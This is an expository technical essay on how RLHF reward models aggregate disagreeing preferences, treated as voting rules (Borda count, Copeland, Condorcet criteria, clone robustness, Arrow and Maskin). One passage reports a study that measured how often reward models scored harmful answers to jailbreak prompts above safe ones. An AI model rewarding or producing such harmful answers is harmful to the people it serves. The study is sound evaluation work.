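
The theorem also needs a free score for each response, which a network with shared parameters may not allow. The simplest case to analyse is a linear reward model, r(y) = θ·x(y), where x(y) is a fixed list of numbers describing the response (its embedding) and θ is a list of weights that training adjusts. Some reward models are close to this, with a single trained layer on top of a frozen language model. The first-order condition becomes

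sum over y of μ(y) · [Borda(y) − f(r(y))] · x(y) = 0.

With free scores, the bracket is zero for every response. A linear model has only one equation per feature, so the brackets can be nonzero as long as they cancel when weighted by each feature. If there are few responses and many features, the model can usually still give each response any score, and the Borda result holds. It may fail once there are more responses than the features can separate. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) point out in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* that no linear rule can reproduce the Borda count in general.

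A reward model that can't set each response's score independently can even rank z above y when everyone prefers y to z. This can't happen when the model can set them independently and each person's preferences are consistent, because anyone who prefers z to a third response then also prefers y to it. So y's win rate is at least as high as z's against every opponent, and y has the higher Borda count.

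For the linear case, suppose three responses have the feature values from Ge and colleagues' proof, with length and warmth as the two features. Suppose also that 60% of people value the sum of the two and 40% just want the response to be short.

| Response | Length | Warmth | Value to the 60% | Value to the 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 2 | 1 | 3 | −2 |
| Medium | 1 | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| Short | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

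The two groups rank the responses in opposite orders. The best-fitting scores are evenly spaced, at 0.54 for long, 0.27 for medium and 0 for short. A weight of 0.27 on length reproduces them exactly, so warmth gets no weight, although most people like it and nobody dislikes it.

Suppose the model scores a new response with length −1 and warmth 2, measured relative to the short response. Both groups value the new response at 1 and the short one at 0, so everyone prefers the new one. But the model gives it −0.27, which is below the short response's score.

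Including the unanimous comparison in the training data might not fix this. Ge and colleagues add a near-copy of each response. Say each copy is 0.01 shorter than its original, and the copy of the short response is also 0.02 warmer. Everyone prefers that copy to its original, so annotators always choose it. If they compare all 15 pairs equally often, the fitted weights are about 0.26 on length and 0.02 on warmth, and the copy still scores 0.002 below its original. A reversal that small between near-identical responses would hardly matter in practice. The new response in the previous paragraph is more worrying, because reward models constantly score responses that nobody has compared.

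Ge and colleagues prove that unanimity can fail for a wide family of convex losses, including the logistic loss that reward models use. Halpern and colleagues explain that each comparison pushes the fit both to order the two responses correctly and to widen the margin between them. A linear model uses the same few weights for all comparisons, so features that matter in many comparisons, or that differ a lot between responses, can outweigh a unanimous preference that depends on a small difference.

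Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, compare this to a limited budget. They show that unanimity can fail with only one annotator if the developer caps the overall size of the weights. Without a cap, disagreement between annotators can have a similar effect, because whenever they split on a pair, the loss penalizes a large score gap in either direction, which keeps the weights small.

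Unanimity can still fail with a more flexible reward model. Hollender and Kraiczy prove this for polynomial rewards of any fixed degree, and for neural networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least two units, given a suitable limit on the size of the parameters. In both proofs, two groups agree on only one pair, and the best fit ranks that pair wrongly. Hollender and Kraiczy conjecture that the result extends to deeper networks and to transformers of a fixed size.

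These proofs cover worst cases, because they fix the model first and then choose responses on which it fails. The number of responses in the construction grows with the model, from 8 for quadratic rewards to 112 for polynomials of degree 10. For the networks, it grows from 27 with two hidden units to about 400,000 with 64, and annotators have to compare every pair. So a larger model does not rule out the problem, but the proofs don't show how often it occurs in practice.

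Unanimous preferences are rare among dozens of annotators. Hollender and Kraiczy are more concerned with methods such as Constitutional AI, in which a model compares responses using a short list of written principles. If we treat each principle as a voter, unanimity becomes common, and a reward model that violates it can give a higher reward to a response that is less helpful and more toxic than another.

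Hollender and Kraiczy also find a case in which the best-fitting linear reward respects every unanimous preference, including those about pairs that are not in the data. In this case, the differences between the embeddings of compared responses point in all directions equally often and have the same length, and at least two voters want different things. Equal coverage of directions is not enough if the lengths vary with direction. Real data will not be this even. To check how far off they are, Hollender and Kraiczy suggest rescaling each difference to the same length and running a principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the differences vary most. If a few directions dominate, the developer can give more weight to comparisons in the neglected directions or collect more of them.

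### How many labels each response gets

Even if the other conditions hold, the theorem describes the ranking learned from unlimited data, and a finite sample can give a different one. In the running example, b leads a only narrowly, with a total win rate of 1.3 to a's 1.2. If annotators label each pair once, b and a are each 38% likely to win more comparisons than the other, and otherwise they tie. With 100 labels per pair, b comes out ahead about 81% of the time. Getting the Borda winner right 95% of the time takes roughly 350 labels per pair, or about 1,050 for this one prompt.

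Reward model datasets are nowhere near this.

| Data | What annotators compared | Labels per pair |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Two responses per conversation | 1 |
| InstructGPT | Four to nine responses per prompt | Mostly 1 |
| HelpSteer2 | Two responses per prompt | Several |
| MultiPref | 10,000 pairs of responses | Several |
| Chatbot Arena | 130 models | About 200 on average |

Estimating a separate score for each of N items on a common scale takes at least on the order of N log N comparisons. A typical reward modelling dataset has only N/2 comparisons for N responses, because each response appears in a single comparison. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) contrasts this with Chatbot Arena, which ranks models rather than responses. Chatbot Arena had 1.7 million comparisons for 130 models, so each model appeared in more than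 26,000 on average.

When a prompt has two responses, each has only one opponent, so its Borda count is just its win rate rescaled. If the pair has one label, the estimated win rate is 0 or 1, and there are no votes to combine within the prompt. Votes combine only when the network treats responses to different prompts as similar, so the result depends on which responses it treats that way.

This can bring back the pairing problem even if the developer samples correctly. Suppose responses come in three styles, which people value like a, b and c in the running example, and the network scores only style. On half of the prompts, the language model produces styles a and b equally often, and on the other half, b and c equally often. Both responses are independent draws on every prompt. But the only pairs of different styles in the pooled data are a against b and b against c, in equal numbers, so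 the reward model puts a ahead of b by 0.41, as in the chain at the start. An auditor should therefore count pairs across the whole dataset as well as within prompts.

Sun and colleagues prove that a neural network trained on embeddings can learn the true preference probabilities as the number of comparisons grows. But their proof assumes that everyone's choices depend on the same true score, so it doesn't cover people who want different things. The guaranteed rate of convergence is also very slow when embeddings have many dimensions. With 100 dimensions, and the bound's smoothness and regularity constants both set to 1, halving its main term takes about 2^51 times as many comparisons. Networks presumably learn much faster in practice, because real preferences depend on far fewer than 100 independent features.

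There is some evidence that labels combine across prompts. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained language-model-based reward models on HH-RLHF, where some labels reflect helpfulness and others harmlessness. They then tested the models on jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a chatbot's safety training, and checked whether each model scored a harmful answer above a safe one. The model trained only on helpfulness labels did so for 52% of the prompts, the one trained only on harmlessness labels for 4%, and the one trained on both for 25%. Training on both sets of labels apparently produced a compromise between the two criteria, even though each comparison used only one of them.

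That result fits the theory, but it does not test whether the compromise follows the Borda count. Testing this would require collecting hundreds of labels on each pair of responses to the same prompt and comparing the resulting Borda counts with the scores of a reward model trained on ordinary data. No published study seems to have done this for text. Until then, an auditor should treat the Borda order as a prediction about the reward model and check it on a few important prompts.

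### The checks in one table

| Condition | Sign of failure | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Both responses are independent draws from μ | Some groups of responses meet much more or less often than 2μ(g)μ(h) | Total wins still match, but the order can differ from Borda, and the top response can have almost no average value |
| The best fit is finite | Some responses never lose to the rest, or never meet them | Gaps grow until training stops, or have no definite value; with ample independent comparisons of every pair, the Borda order survives |
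| Any penalty on scores treats responses alike | λ is close to or larger than μ(y) for some response | Scores of rare responses shrink towards zero, which can change the order |
| Each response has its own score | Many more responses than features, or embedding differences that mostly point in a few directions | The order can depart from Borda and can even reverse a unanimous preference |
| Each pair has many labels | One or a few labels per pair | The order within a prompt depends mainly on how the network generalizes from other prompts |

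## Seeing how the choice of compared responses changes the winner

The winner depends on which responses the developer sampled, even when a training run meets every condition of the theorem. The Borda count averages a response's win rates over opponents drawn from μ, so a different μ can give a different average even if everyone's preferences stay the same.

In the running example, μ gave a, b and c equal shares. For any other shares, we can subtract b's row of win rates from a's:

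Borda(a) − Borda(b) = 0.1μ(a) + 0.1μ(b) − 0.3μ(c).

The shares add up to 1, so the right side equals 0.1 − 0.4μ(c). Response b therefore outranks a exactly when c makes up more than a quarter of the sampled responses. How the rest is split between a and b doesn't affect their order. The table gives the Borda counts when a and b split it equally.

| Share of c | Borda(a) | Borda(b) | Borda(c) | Ranked first |
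|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.28 | a |
| 25% | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.31 | a and b tie |
| 33% | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.33 | b |
| 50% | 0.58 | 0.68 | 0.38 | b |

Response c comes last in every row and only 10% of people like it best, but the share of comparisons that include it decides whether a or b wins. Response b beats c 90% of the time, while a beats c only 60% of the time, so extra comparisons with c help b more than a. Without c, a would win because more people prefer it to b.

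The same subtraction works for any two responses y and z:

Borda(y) − Borda(z) = (μ(y) + μ(z)) · (P(y≻z) − ½) + sum over x of μ(x) · (P(y≻x) − P(z≻x)),

where x runs over the other responses. If y's win rate is at least as high as z's against every opponent, no choice of μ can put z above y. An auditor can check this by comparing two rows of the win-rate table. The rows for b and c are 0.4, 0.5, 0.9 and 0.4, 0.1, 0.5, so c can never outrank b. Between a and b the result depends on the opponent, so their order depends on μ.

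More labels do not remove the dependence, and would only make each developer more certain of a different answer. The earlier fit, with c at a third of the sample, already assumed unlimited labels. With unlimited labels and c at a tenth, a's score is 0.25 higher than b's. If the starting model produces a and b equally often and β is 0.1, the trained language model then produces a about 12 times as often as b, whereas with c at a third it favoured b.

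Developers usually sample responses from a language model, so μ depends on that model's tendencies, the sampling settings and any filtering, none of which measures what people want. Whoever chooses the responses can change the winner, by accident or on purpose. In the worst case, a mismatch between μ and the starting model makes the loss of average welfare exponentially large.

### How small a change is enough

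Shirali and colleagues give an example in which a tiny shift in μ changes the winner. Two equally common types of people value three responses as follows, and each person chooses with Bradley–Terry noise.

| | y₁ | y₂ | y₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type A | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| Type B | 3 | 9 | 4 |

The developer samples y₁ and y₂ equally often. Raising the share of y₃ from 2% to 4% moves y₁ from second place to first. The change happens at a share of about 3.7%.

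The example is less alarming than it looks, because y₁ and y₂ are almost tied. In a direct vote y₂ wins 50.2% to 49.8%, so a slight advantage against y₃ is enough to put y₁ ahead. When y₃ has a 2% share, it would take well over a million comparisons on this one prompt to establish reliably which of the two comes first. In the running example the gaps are larger, and a developer's share of c could easily fall on either side of the threshold.

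To find out how often this happens with real opinions, Shirali and colleagues used 1,519 questions from 19 surveys by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation. Survey respondents pick one answer rather than comparing answers in pairs, so the researchers had to estimate the win rates with a model. They grouped respondents by political leaning and assumed that each group picks an answer with probability proportional to e^r, where r is the group's reward for that answer. This is the Luce–Shepard model, which extends the Bradley–Terry model to more than two options. If half of a group picks one answer and a quarter picks another, the model implies that a member of the group prefers the more popular answer two times out of three. Averaging over the groups gives the win rates, which we can use to calculate Borda counts for any μ.

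They started with a uniform μ and looked for the smallest change that would swap two answers in the ranking while keeping every answer's share above zero. They measured the change by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the old and new shares, or equivalently the amount of probability moved between answers. In the running example, cutting c's share from a third to a quarter is a distance of about 0.08.

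Some choice of μ changed the order of the answers in 306 questions (20%) and the top answer in 136 (9%). Half of the 306, or about one question in ten overall, changed order at a distance of less than 0.23 from a uniform μ.

Shirali and colleagues call a shift of 0.23 modest, but on a question with four answers it is nearly enough to remove one answer from the sample. However, a language model's responses are rarely close to uniform. The remaining 80% of questions kept the same order whatever the shares. One likely reason is that political groups often answer alike, as Shirali and colleagues note in explaining a related result. If all groups had the same rewards, a single Bradley–Terry model would fit the pooled data exactly and μ could not affect the order.

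The estimates also depend on the choice model, which treats differences within a political group as noise around shared values, though some are surely differences in opinion. Many of the answers also form a scale, so a person who picks "very likely" probably prefers "somewhat likely" to "not at all likely", whatever the rest of the group picked. The true share of sensitive questions could be higher or lower than 20%.

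One of the questions asked 5,101 people how likely they were to seriously consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. About 45% of them leaned Republican, 48% leaned Democratic, and 7% leaned toward neither party or refused to say. With a uniform μ, "not too likely" has the highest Borda count, although it is the second or third choice of each group. Another μ, at a distance of 0.2 from uniform, gives a different answer the highest count.

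### Near-duplicates

Developers are most likely to change μ without noticing when their data contain clones, which are near-duplicates of a response already in the comparison set. Halpern and colleagues explain that language models produce many clones because, for a given prompt, most of a model's probability falls on a few kinds of answer. Repeated sampling then produces the same answer with different wording, order or length, and each variant adds to the weight of its kind in μ.

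Suppose annotators compare five responses to the prompt in the running example, all sampled equally often. Two are wordings of a, two are wordings of b and one is c. c has a 20% share, and both wordings of a rank above both wordings of b. If the developer adds a second wording of c, the response with the lowest Borda count, c's share rises to a third and b comes first. Extra wordings of a or b would have favoured a, because a wins the vote between them.

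*Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) formally defines robustness to approximate clones. It represents each response as a point in space, for example by its embedding, so that similar responses are close together. A training method is robust if, for every tolerance δ > 0, there is a distance ε > 0 such that adding a clone within ε of an existing response gives the clone a score within δ of the original's and changes no existing response's score by more than δ. The definition assumes that the datasets with and without the clone both contain the true win rates, so it excludes changes due to sampling noise.

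This is stricter than independence of clones, the usual requirement for voting rules. The economist Nicolaus Tideman introduced that requirement in 1987, and it applies only to the choice of winner. Reward models need the stricter version because the language model trains on all the scores.

The standard Bradley–Terry fit is not robust to approximate clones. When developers sample all responses equally often, a new response gets the same weight as any other, so its effect on the scores does not shrink to zero as it becomes more similar to an existing response. Procaccia and colleagues prove this with three responses, d, e and f. Response d beats e 64% of the time, e beats f 64% of the time and f beats d 55% of the time. The Borda counts are 0.53 for d, 0.50 for e and 0.47 for f. Adding an exact copy of f changes them to 0.51 for d, 0.53 for e and 0.48 for each copy of f, so e overtakes d.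 Developers could find and merge exact copies before training, but this would miss a copy with a single word changed, which would cause the same problem.

They also tested this on generated text. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, wrote short descriptions of Paris that focused on food, art or romance. The same model then simulated three types of annotator, making up 40%, 30% and 30% of the population, whose tastes had the same circular pattern as in the proof. Romance usually beat art, art usually beat food and food usually beat romance. A second dataset added descriptions that focused on restaurants, near-duplicates of the food descriptions. Each dataset had 1,000 comparisons. A neural network trained in the standard way gave romance the highest average score on the original data and art the highest on the data with the restaurant descriptions.

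The theory predicts this change, since art does better than romance against food. But the researchers set up the experiment to produce it by choosing the topics and simulating annotators with assigned tastes. Procaccia and colleagues say that their case study does not show how common clones are in practice, and that a model asked simply to describe Paris might give more balanced answers.

### Weighting responses by how distinctive they are

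Procaccia and colleagues fix the problem by weighting each response by how much of the space of possible responses, S, it represents. The weight w(y) is the probability that y is the closest response in the dataset to a point picked at random from S, with ties split evenly. Two near-duplicates divide one region between them, so together they get about as much weight as a single response would.

In their illustration, S is a unit square and the dataset has responses at three of its corners, (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1), with weights 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. Adding a clone of the response at (1, 1), placed at (0.9, 1), gives the clone a weight of 0.395 and cuts the original's to 0.025. The pair's combined weight of 0.42 is not far from the original 0.375, and a closer clone would change it less.

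The new loss multiplies each comparison by the weights of both responses:

−sum over y and z of w(y) · w(z) · P(y≻z) · log σ(r(y) − r(z)) + (λ/2) · sum over y of w(y) · r(y)².

The weights also appear in the penalty on large scores, so they cancel in the first-order condition:

sum over z of w(z) · P(y≻z) = λ · r(y) + sum over z of w(z) · σ(r(y) − r(z)).

As in the original proof, the scores therefore rank responses by the left side, which is the Borda count with w in place of μ. Procaccia and colleagues prove that this method is robust to approximate clones if each person's values change gradually across the space. In the Paris experiment, the average scores for the three topics were about the same with and without the restaurant descriptions.

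The result still depends on a sampling distribution, but the developer now chooses it explicitly. Procaccia and colleagues show that the weighted loss approximates the loss from comparing every possible response in S equally often. To get the ranking for another distribution μ′ from comparisons sampled under μ, developers can multiply the loss on each comparison between y and z by μ′(y)μ′(z) ÷ (μ(y)μ(z)), as long as μ gives every response some chance of appearing.

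The choice of embedding can decide the winner. Suppose an embedding places responses on a line from 0 to 1, with a at 0 and c at 1. If b is at 0.4, points above 0.7 are closest to c, so c gets a weight of 0.3 and b wins. If another embedding puts b at 0.6, c's weight is only 0.2 and a wins, even though people's preferences are the same. Halpern and colleagues note that the guarantee holds only relative to a chosen embedding, distance measure and space S, so the developer still has to decide when two responses count as similar.

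S is hard to choose for text. In the Paris experiment, Procaccia and colleagues took S to be a cube in a space of up to 1,500 dimensions, and they acknowledge that many of its points may not correspond to a reasonable answer. They repeated the analysis with a space closer to the observed responses and again found that the clones had little effect, but the experiment covers one prompt with three topics. The theory also assumes many comparisons of every pair, which reward modelling datasets lack. They suggest first grouping similar responses and treating each group as a single option, although the grouping would need its own measure of similarity.

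### Irrelevant alternatives and Maskin's defence of Borda

Voting theorists have long objected that the Borda count lets other options affect the order of two options. This violates independence of irrelevant alternatives, which requires the ranking of two options to depend only on how each person ranks those two against each other. The economist Kenneth Arrow introduced this requirement around 1950 and proved that, with three or more options, no ranking rule can satisfy it together with three much weaker conditions: accepting any set of individual rankings, respecting unanimous preferences and not simply copying one person's ranking.

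*Arrow's single peaked domains, richness, and domains for plurality* (2024) distinguishes two versions of the requirement. In Arrow's version, the list of options is fixed and people change how they rank the other options. In the second version, named after the mathematician John Nash, the list itself changes.

The Borda count fails both versions. For Nash's version, Shirali and colleagues start with only y₁ and y₂ from their example, where y₂ narrowly wins. They then add a response that both types value at 2, which is neither type's favourite. With equal sampling, y₁ now wins with a Borda count of 0.62 to y₂'s 0.55. For Arrow's version, suppose that in the running example with equal shares, the 30% group, who rank the responses b, c, a, move c to last place. Everyone still ranks a and b in the same order relative to each other, but a's Borda count rises from 0.57 to 0.67 while b's stays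 at 0.60, so a now wins.

Maskin (2024), in *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition*, argues that a good voting rule should violate Arrow's version of independence in cases like this, because the position of c is evidence of how strongly people prefer one of a and b to the other. With three options, someone who ranks c between b and a has put them first and last, and so probably sees a bigger difference between them than someone who ranks them next to each other. Maskin proves that this holds on average for an observer who has no information that distinguishes the options in advance.

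He therefore proposes a weaker condition. The ranking of two options may depend only on how each person ranks them and how many other options each person places between them. The Borda count uses this information by counting each person's vote once for each place separating a and b. In the running example, the 60% group ranks a one place above b, so a gets 60 points per 100 people. The 30% group ranks b two places above a and the 10% group ranks it one place above, so b gets 70 points. After the 30% group moves c to last place, b gets only 40 points.

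The weaker condition still prevents spoilers, which Maskin sees as the main reason for wanting independence. His example is loosely based on the 2016 Republican primaries. Suppose 40% of voters rank Trump > Kasich > Rubio, 25% rank Rubio > Kasich > Trump, and 35% rank Kasich > Trump > Rubio. If only first choices count, Trump wins with 40%, although 60% prefer Kasich to him. If Rubio's supporters moved Rubio to last place, Kasich would win. Counting only first choices therefore violates Maskin's condition, which requires the same order of Kasich and Trump in both cases because nobody ever ranks Rubio between them.

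Maskin then proves, for a continuous population of voters, that the Borda count is the only rule that satisfies this condition along with several others that almost all standard rules meet, such as treating all voters and all options equally. Barokas and Nitzan (2025), in *Borda rule and arrow's independence condition in finite societies*, extend the result to finitely many voters by also requiring that small changes in preferences not affect the outcome too much. *Good election rules with more than three candidates are Borda* (2024) also reaches the Borda count for finitely many voters when there are more than three options. For three options, however, Gendler (2024), in *Non-Borda elections under relaxed IIA conditions*, constructs rules that satisfy Maskin's weaker condition and other sensible criteria but are far from the Borda count. Maskin rules these out with a further requirement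 about combining groups of voters who agree on the full ranking.

Maskin's argument gives a developer a reason to accept that other responses affect the order of a and b. But the inference about strength of feeling holds only on average and fails in the running example. The 60% group ranks a and b next to each other, although it values a at 10 and b at 3. The 30% group ranks c between b and a, although its values for a and b differ by only 3.

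The argument also doesn't justify weighting each response by how often it is sampled. Maskin's theorem assumes a fixed list of options and treats a candidate who doesn't run as one whom everybody ranks last, so it doesn't cover a developer who adds paraphrases that some people rank in the middle. A developer who can see that several responses are paraphrases also knows more about them than Maskin's observer does. Suppose the comparison set contains ten wordings of c, each sampled as often as a and b. The 30% group now ranks b 11 places above a, although it doesn't prefer b to a any more strongly than before. As a result, b's lead over a grows from 10 points (70 against 60) to 280 (340 against 60).

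## Comparing the result with majority choice

Sixty percent of people prefer a to b no matter how many paraphrases of c a developer adds. Head-to-head majorities depend only on people's preferences, so we can compare the reward model's ranking against the same standard for any μ.

### Where the two agree

With two responses, the Borda count is a rescaled win rate, so the reward model gives the higher score to the response that most people prefer. In a dataset with two responses per prompt, such as HH-RLHF, the reward model's ranking can therefore differ from majority choice only when the network carries over what it learned on other prompts.

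They also agree when everyone shares one Bradley–Terry scale, since the majority in each contest then follows the scale, as the Borda count does.

Even without the scale, the Borda and majority orders match for every μ as long as the winner of each head-to-head contest does at least as well as the loser against every third response. The running example doesn't meet this condition.

### Why b overtakes a

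It helps to rewrite the Borda count in terms of margins. Let m(y,z) = P(y≻z) − P(z≻y) be the margin by which y beats z. Then

Borda(y) = ½ + ½ · average of m(y,z) over z drawn from μ.

In the running example, b beats c by 80 votes per 100 people and loses to a by 20, so its net total is 60, compared with 40 for a. Majority choice depends only on which response wins each pair, so b's large margin over c doesn't make up for its loss to a.

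*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives an even smaller example, in which five people rank colours. Two rank red above green above blue, and three rank blue above red above green. Red gets 7 Borda points, blue 6 and green 2, so a reward model would score red highest although three of the five like blue best. In both this example and the running one, the first choice of more than half the people loses. The Borda count therefore violates even majority consistency, which requires such a response to win.

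### Two guarantees

The Borda count still respects majorities to a limited extent. A Condorcet loser never comes first, and a Condorcet winner never comes last.

A Condorcet loser can't have the highest Borda count, and a Condorcet winner can't have the lowest. If we draw y and z independently from μ, the average Borda count is the average of P(y≻z) over these draws. Swapping y and z doesn't change their joint distribution, and P(y≻z) + P(z≻y) = 1, so the average is ½. A Condorcet loser has a win rate below ½ against every other response and exactly ½ against itself, so its Borda count is below ½. Some other response must then have a Borda count above ½. The same argument with the inequalities reversed proves the claim about a Condorcet winner.

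The guarantees also hold under uneven pairing, even though the Borda ranking does not. Suppose a Condorcet loser had the highest score. Its fitted win rate against every other response would be at least ½, so its fitted wins would make up at least half of its comparisons. But the first-order condition requires fitted wins to equal actual wins, and a Condorcet loser wins fewer than half of its comparisons. The argument holds for any choice of pairs, provided that the best fit is finite, each response has its own score and the loser appears in at least one comparison.

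The guarantees are weak, though. Suppose ten responses are sampled equally, and 51% of people rank one of them first while 49% rank it last. Eight of the others are about equally good, and everyone ranks the tenth below those eight. The divisive response is the Condorcet winner, with 51% against each opponent and a Borda count of 0.51. The eight have Borda counts of 0.55 because each of them beats the tenth unanimously, so the Condorcet winner ranks ninth out of ten by Borda count.

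### Majority cycles

Sometimes there is no Condorcet winner, even when every annotator is consistent. *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) uses the classic example, in which a third of people rank three responses y₁ ≻ y₂ ≻ y₃, a third rank them y₂ ≻ y₃ ≻ y₁, and a third rank them y₃ ≻ y₁ ≻ y₂. Two thirds then prefer y₁ to y₂, two thirds y₂ to y₃, and two thirds y₃ to y₁.

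No set of scores can reproduce this majority cycle, since r(y₁) would have to be greater than itself. All three responses have the same Borda count, so the reward model scores them equally, and the trained language model keeps producing them in the same proportions as before training. An auditor who sees three equal scores can't tell whether people are indifferent or sharply divided.

Less symmetrical cycles give unequal scores. In the cycle of d, e and f from the previous section, the best fit scores d at 0.12, e at 0 and f at −0.12. It ranks d first and f last, although 55% of people prefer f to d. Any ranking of the three would contradict some majority, and here the Borda count contradicts the smallest one. But the running example shows that it can also contradict a majority when there is no cycle.

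If all six rankings of three responses are equally likely and the population is large, the chance of a cycle is about 9%. Xiao and colleagues cite a result that even with three annotators, the chance of a cycle somewhere approaches 1 as the number of responses grows. These figures probably overstate the problem, because real opinions are much less scattered than random rankings, and a cycle among mediocre responses is harmless if some other response beats them all.

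### Replacing several labels with their majority vote

Developers who collect several labels per pair often keep only the majority's choice, which replaces each win rate with 1 or 0. The proof of the Borda theorem doesn't depend on where the win rates come from, so the scores now rank responses by the average of these ones and zeros. If μ is uniform, this ranks responses by the number of head-to-head contests they win, which is the Copeland rule.

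In the running example, the labels become a over b, a over c and b over c. Response a wins two contests, b one and c none, so a comes first. It also stays first for any μ that includes it. Its average is 1 − μ(a)/2, because it beats every other response and ties with itself, while each rival loses to it and so averages at most 1 − μ(a). Extra paraphrases of c no longer help b. This protection requires a Condorcet winner. If a developer adds an exact copy of f to the cycle of d, e and f, e wins two contests and moves ahead of d and f, just as it did under the Borda count.

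The best fit is no longer finite. Response a never loses under these labels, so Ford's condition fails and training can always lower the loss by raising a's score. The same happens whenever majorities are transitive, meaning that they put the responses in a single order. A pair in the wrong order adds at least log 2, or about 0.69, to the loss, so once the total loss over all pairs falls below log 2, every pair must be in the majority's order. But the size of the gaps between scores depends on when training stops or on the penalty.

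For example, with (λ/2)Σr(y)² added to the loss on the three majority labels, a leads b by 1.76 at λ = 0.1, 3.39 at λ = 0.01, and 5.25 at λ = 0.001. The scores would be the same if 51% or 99% of people preferred a, rather than 60%.

The choice of labels also changes what the language model produces. Suppose the model starts out producing a, b and c equally often, with β = 1. Scores fitted to the individual labels gave b 46% of the time, a 40% and c 14%. With majority labels and λ = 0.01, the exact solution produces a 97% of the time and b 3%, although 40% of people like a least.

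In practice, a "majority" is usually the majority vote of a few annotators, which can differ from that of the population. If a developer collects many labels for each pair, each decided by a small panel drawn at random, the training data show how often panels choose each response.

| Annotators per vote | a over b | a over c | b over c | a's total | b's total | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
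| 1 | 60% | 60% | 90% | 1.20 | 1.30 | b |
| 3 | 65% | 65% | 97% | 1.30 | 1.32 | b |
| 5 | 68% | 68% | 99% | 1.37 | 1.31 | a |
| Unlimited | 100% | 100% | 100% | 2 | 1 | a |

With panels of three, the reward model still ranks b first. Small panels give a rule between the Borda count and the Copeland rule, so an auditor needs to know whether the developer took a vote and how large the panels were.

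Halpern and colleagues write that many prominent deployments use majority votes and treat the split in votes as noise. Their citations include OpenAI's 2020 paper on summarization and Anthropic's papers on Constitutional AI and red teaming (paying people to provoke harmful output). Some of these may not fit that description exactly. In Constitutional AI, for instance, the harmlessness labels come from a language model's probabilities for two answers, not from a vote among people. Xiao and colleagues mention studies that assume deployed models train on aggregated labels, and cite the papers behind two public datasets, HelpSteer and OpenAssistant.

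### Which rules pooled win rates allow

Borda and Copeland can both be computed from the win rates alone. Voting theorists call such rules C2 rules, and Siththaranjan and colleagues determine in an appendix which common voting rules are C2.

Most positional scoring rules do not. These rules give a response a fixed number of points for each place on a ballot. Plurality, for example, gives 1 point for first place and 0 for the rest. The proof compares two populations of two people each.

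| Population | First person | Second person |
|---|---|---|
| One | b, a, c | c, a, b |
| Two | a, b, c | c, b, a |

In both populations every pair splits evenly, so every win rate is ½ and pooled comparisons can't distinguish the two populations. Suppose a rule gives p, q and s points for first, second and third place. In population one, a gets 2q and b gets p + s. In population two, a gets p + s and b gets 2q. Unless 2q = p + s, the rule ranks a and b in opposite orders in the two populations, so it can't be a function of the win rates. If 2q = p + s, the steps between places are equal, and the rule is the Borda count up to rescaling. Applying the same argument to any three neighbouring places extends the result to longer ballots.

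The Copeland rule qualifies, and so does maximin, which usually scores a response by its lowest win rate against any opponent. In the running example these are 0.6 for a, 0.4 for b and 0.1 for c, so maximin also picks a. (Siththaranjan and colleagues write maximin with majority outcomes in place of win rates. That version only separates a Condorcet winner from everything else.)

A developer whose pooled comparisons include enough labels to estimate the win rates can choose between the Borda count and majority rules without collecting new kinds of data. Siththaranjan and colleagues suggest learning the win rates first and then picking the rule.

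The choice is harder to carry out with a restricted reward model. According to Xiao and colleagues, the majority-vote loss still follows transitive majorities when the reward is linear, but it can fail other requirements, such as respecting unanimous preferences. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) replaces the loss with a linear program and proves that any feasible solution gives a reward that respects unanimity, ranks any Condorcet winner first, and follows the majority order when majorities are transitive.

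### Does one label per comparison solve the problem?

Xiao and colleagues ask why the standard method works so well if it violates nearly every majority requirement in voting theory. They answer that the violations disappear with the way developers collect labels in practice.

When exactly one annotator compares each pair of responses, every win rate in the dataset is 0 or 1, as if the developer had taken a majority vote. The standard fit therefore ranks responses in the same order as the Copeland rule. This holds even if different annotators label different pairs and the labels form cycles. A response that wins all its comparisons comes first, and if the labels put the responses in a single order, the scores follow that order.

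For datasets with several labels per pair, they propose the majority-vote loss described above:

−sum over pairs y, z of 1[P(y≻z) > ½] · log σ(r(y) − r(z)),

where 1[·] is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. They call this Copeland RLHF, and show that it meets all the majority requirements and respects unanimity when annotators have complete rankings. The proof uses the first-order condition, so it presupposes a finite best fit, which never exists when there is a Condorcet winner. The conclusion still holds if the developer adds a small penalty on large scores and samples all pairs equally often.

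The assumption is realistic for much of the data that developers use, because a second label for every pair would roughly double the cost. InstructGPT mostly fits it, but MultiPref and HelpSteer2 do not. Xiao and colleagues call the good behaviour "largely incidental", a by-product of cost, and warn that it will disappear if developers collect more labels per pair.

I think the more serious problem is that, under the assumption, each "majority" is one person. Suppose three different annotators each label one pair in the running example. Their labels make *a* the winner 36% of the time, *b* 36% and *c* 4%, and form a cycle the other 24%. The theorem guarantees that the scores will agree with whichever labels the developer happened to get. If a single contractor ranks all three responses, as at OpenAI, the scores copy that person's ranking, and *a* comes first 60% of the time.

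The guarantee also applies to only one prompt at a time, with a separate score for each response. A network that learns across thousands of prompts sees many single labels on similar pairs, and these labels average out to the population's win rates. This is the case in the first row of the panel table, where b comes first. So the result doesn't show that standard reward models follow the majority of the population. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) repeats the result with the single-evaluator condition, but a reader could easily read too much into it.

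Xiao and colleagues' explanation doesn't really solve the puzzle either. They offer no experiment that distinguishes it from the simpler explanation that the method works well on tasks where people mostly agree. On those tasks, the Borda count and majority choice pick the same response.

### Which rule is better?

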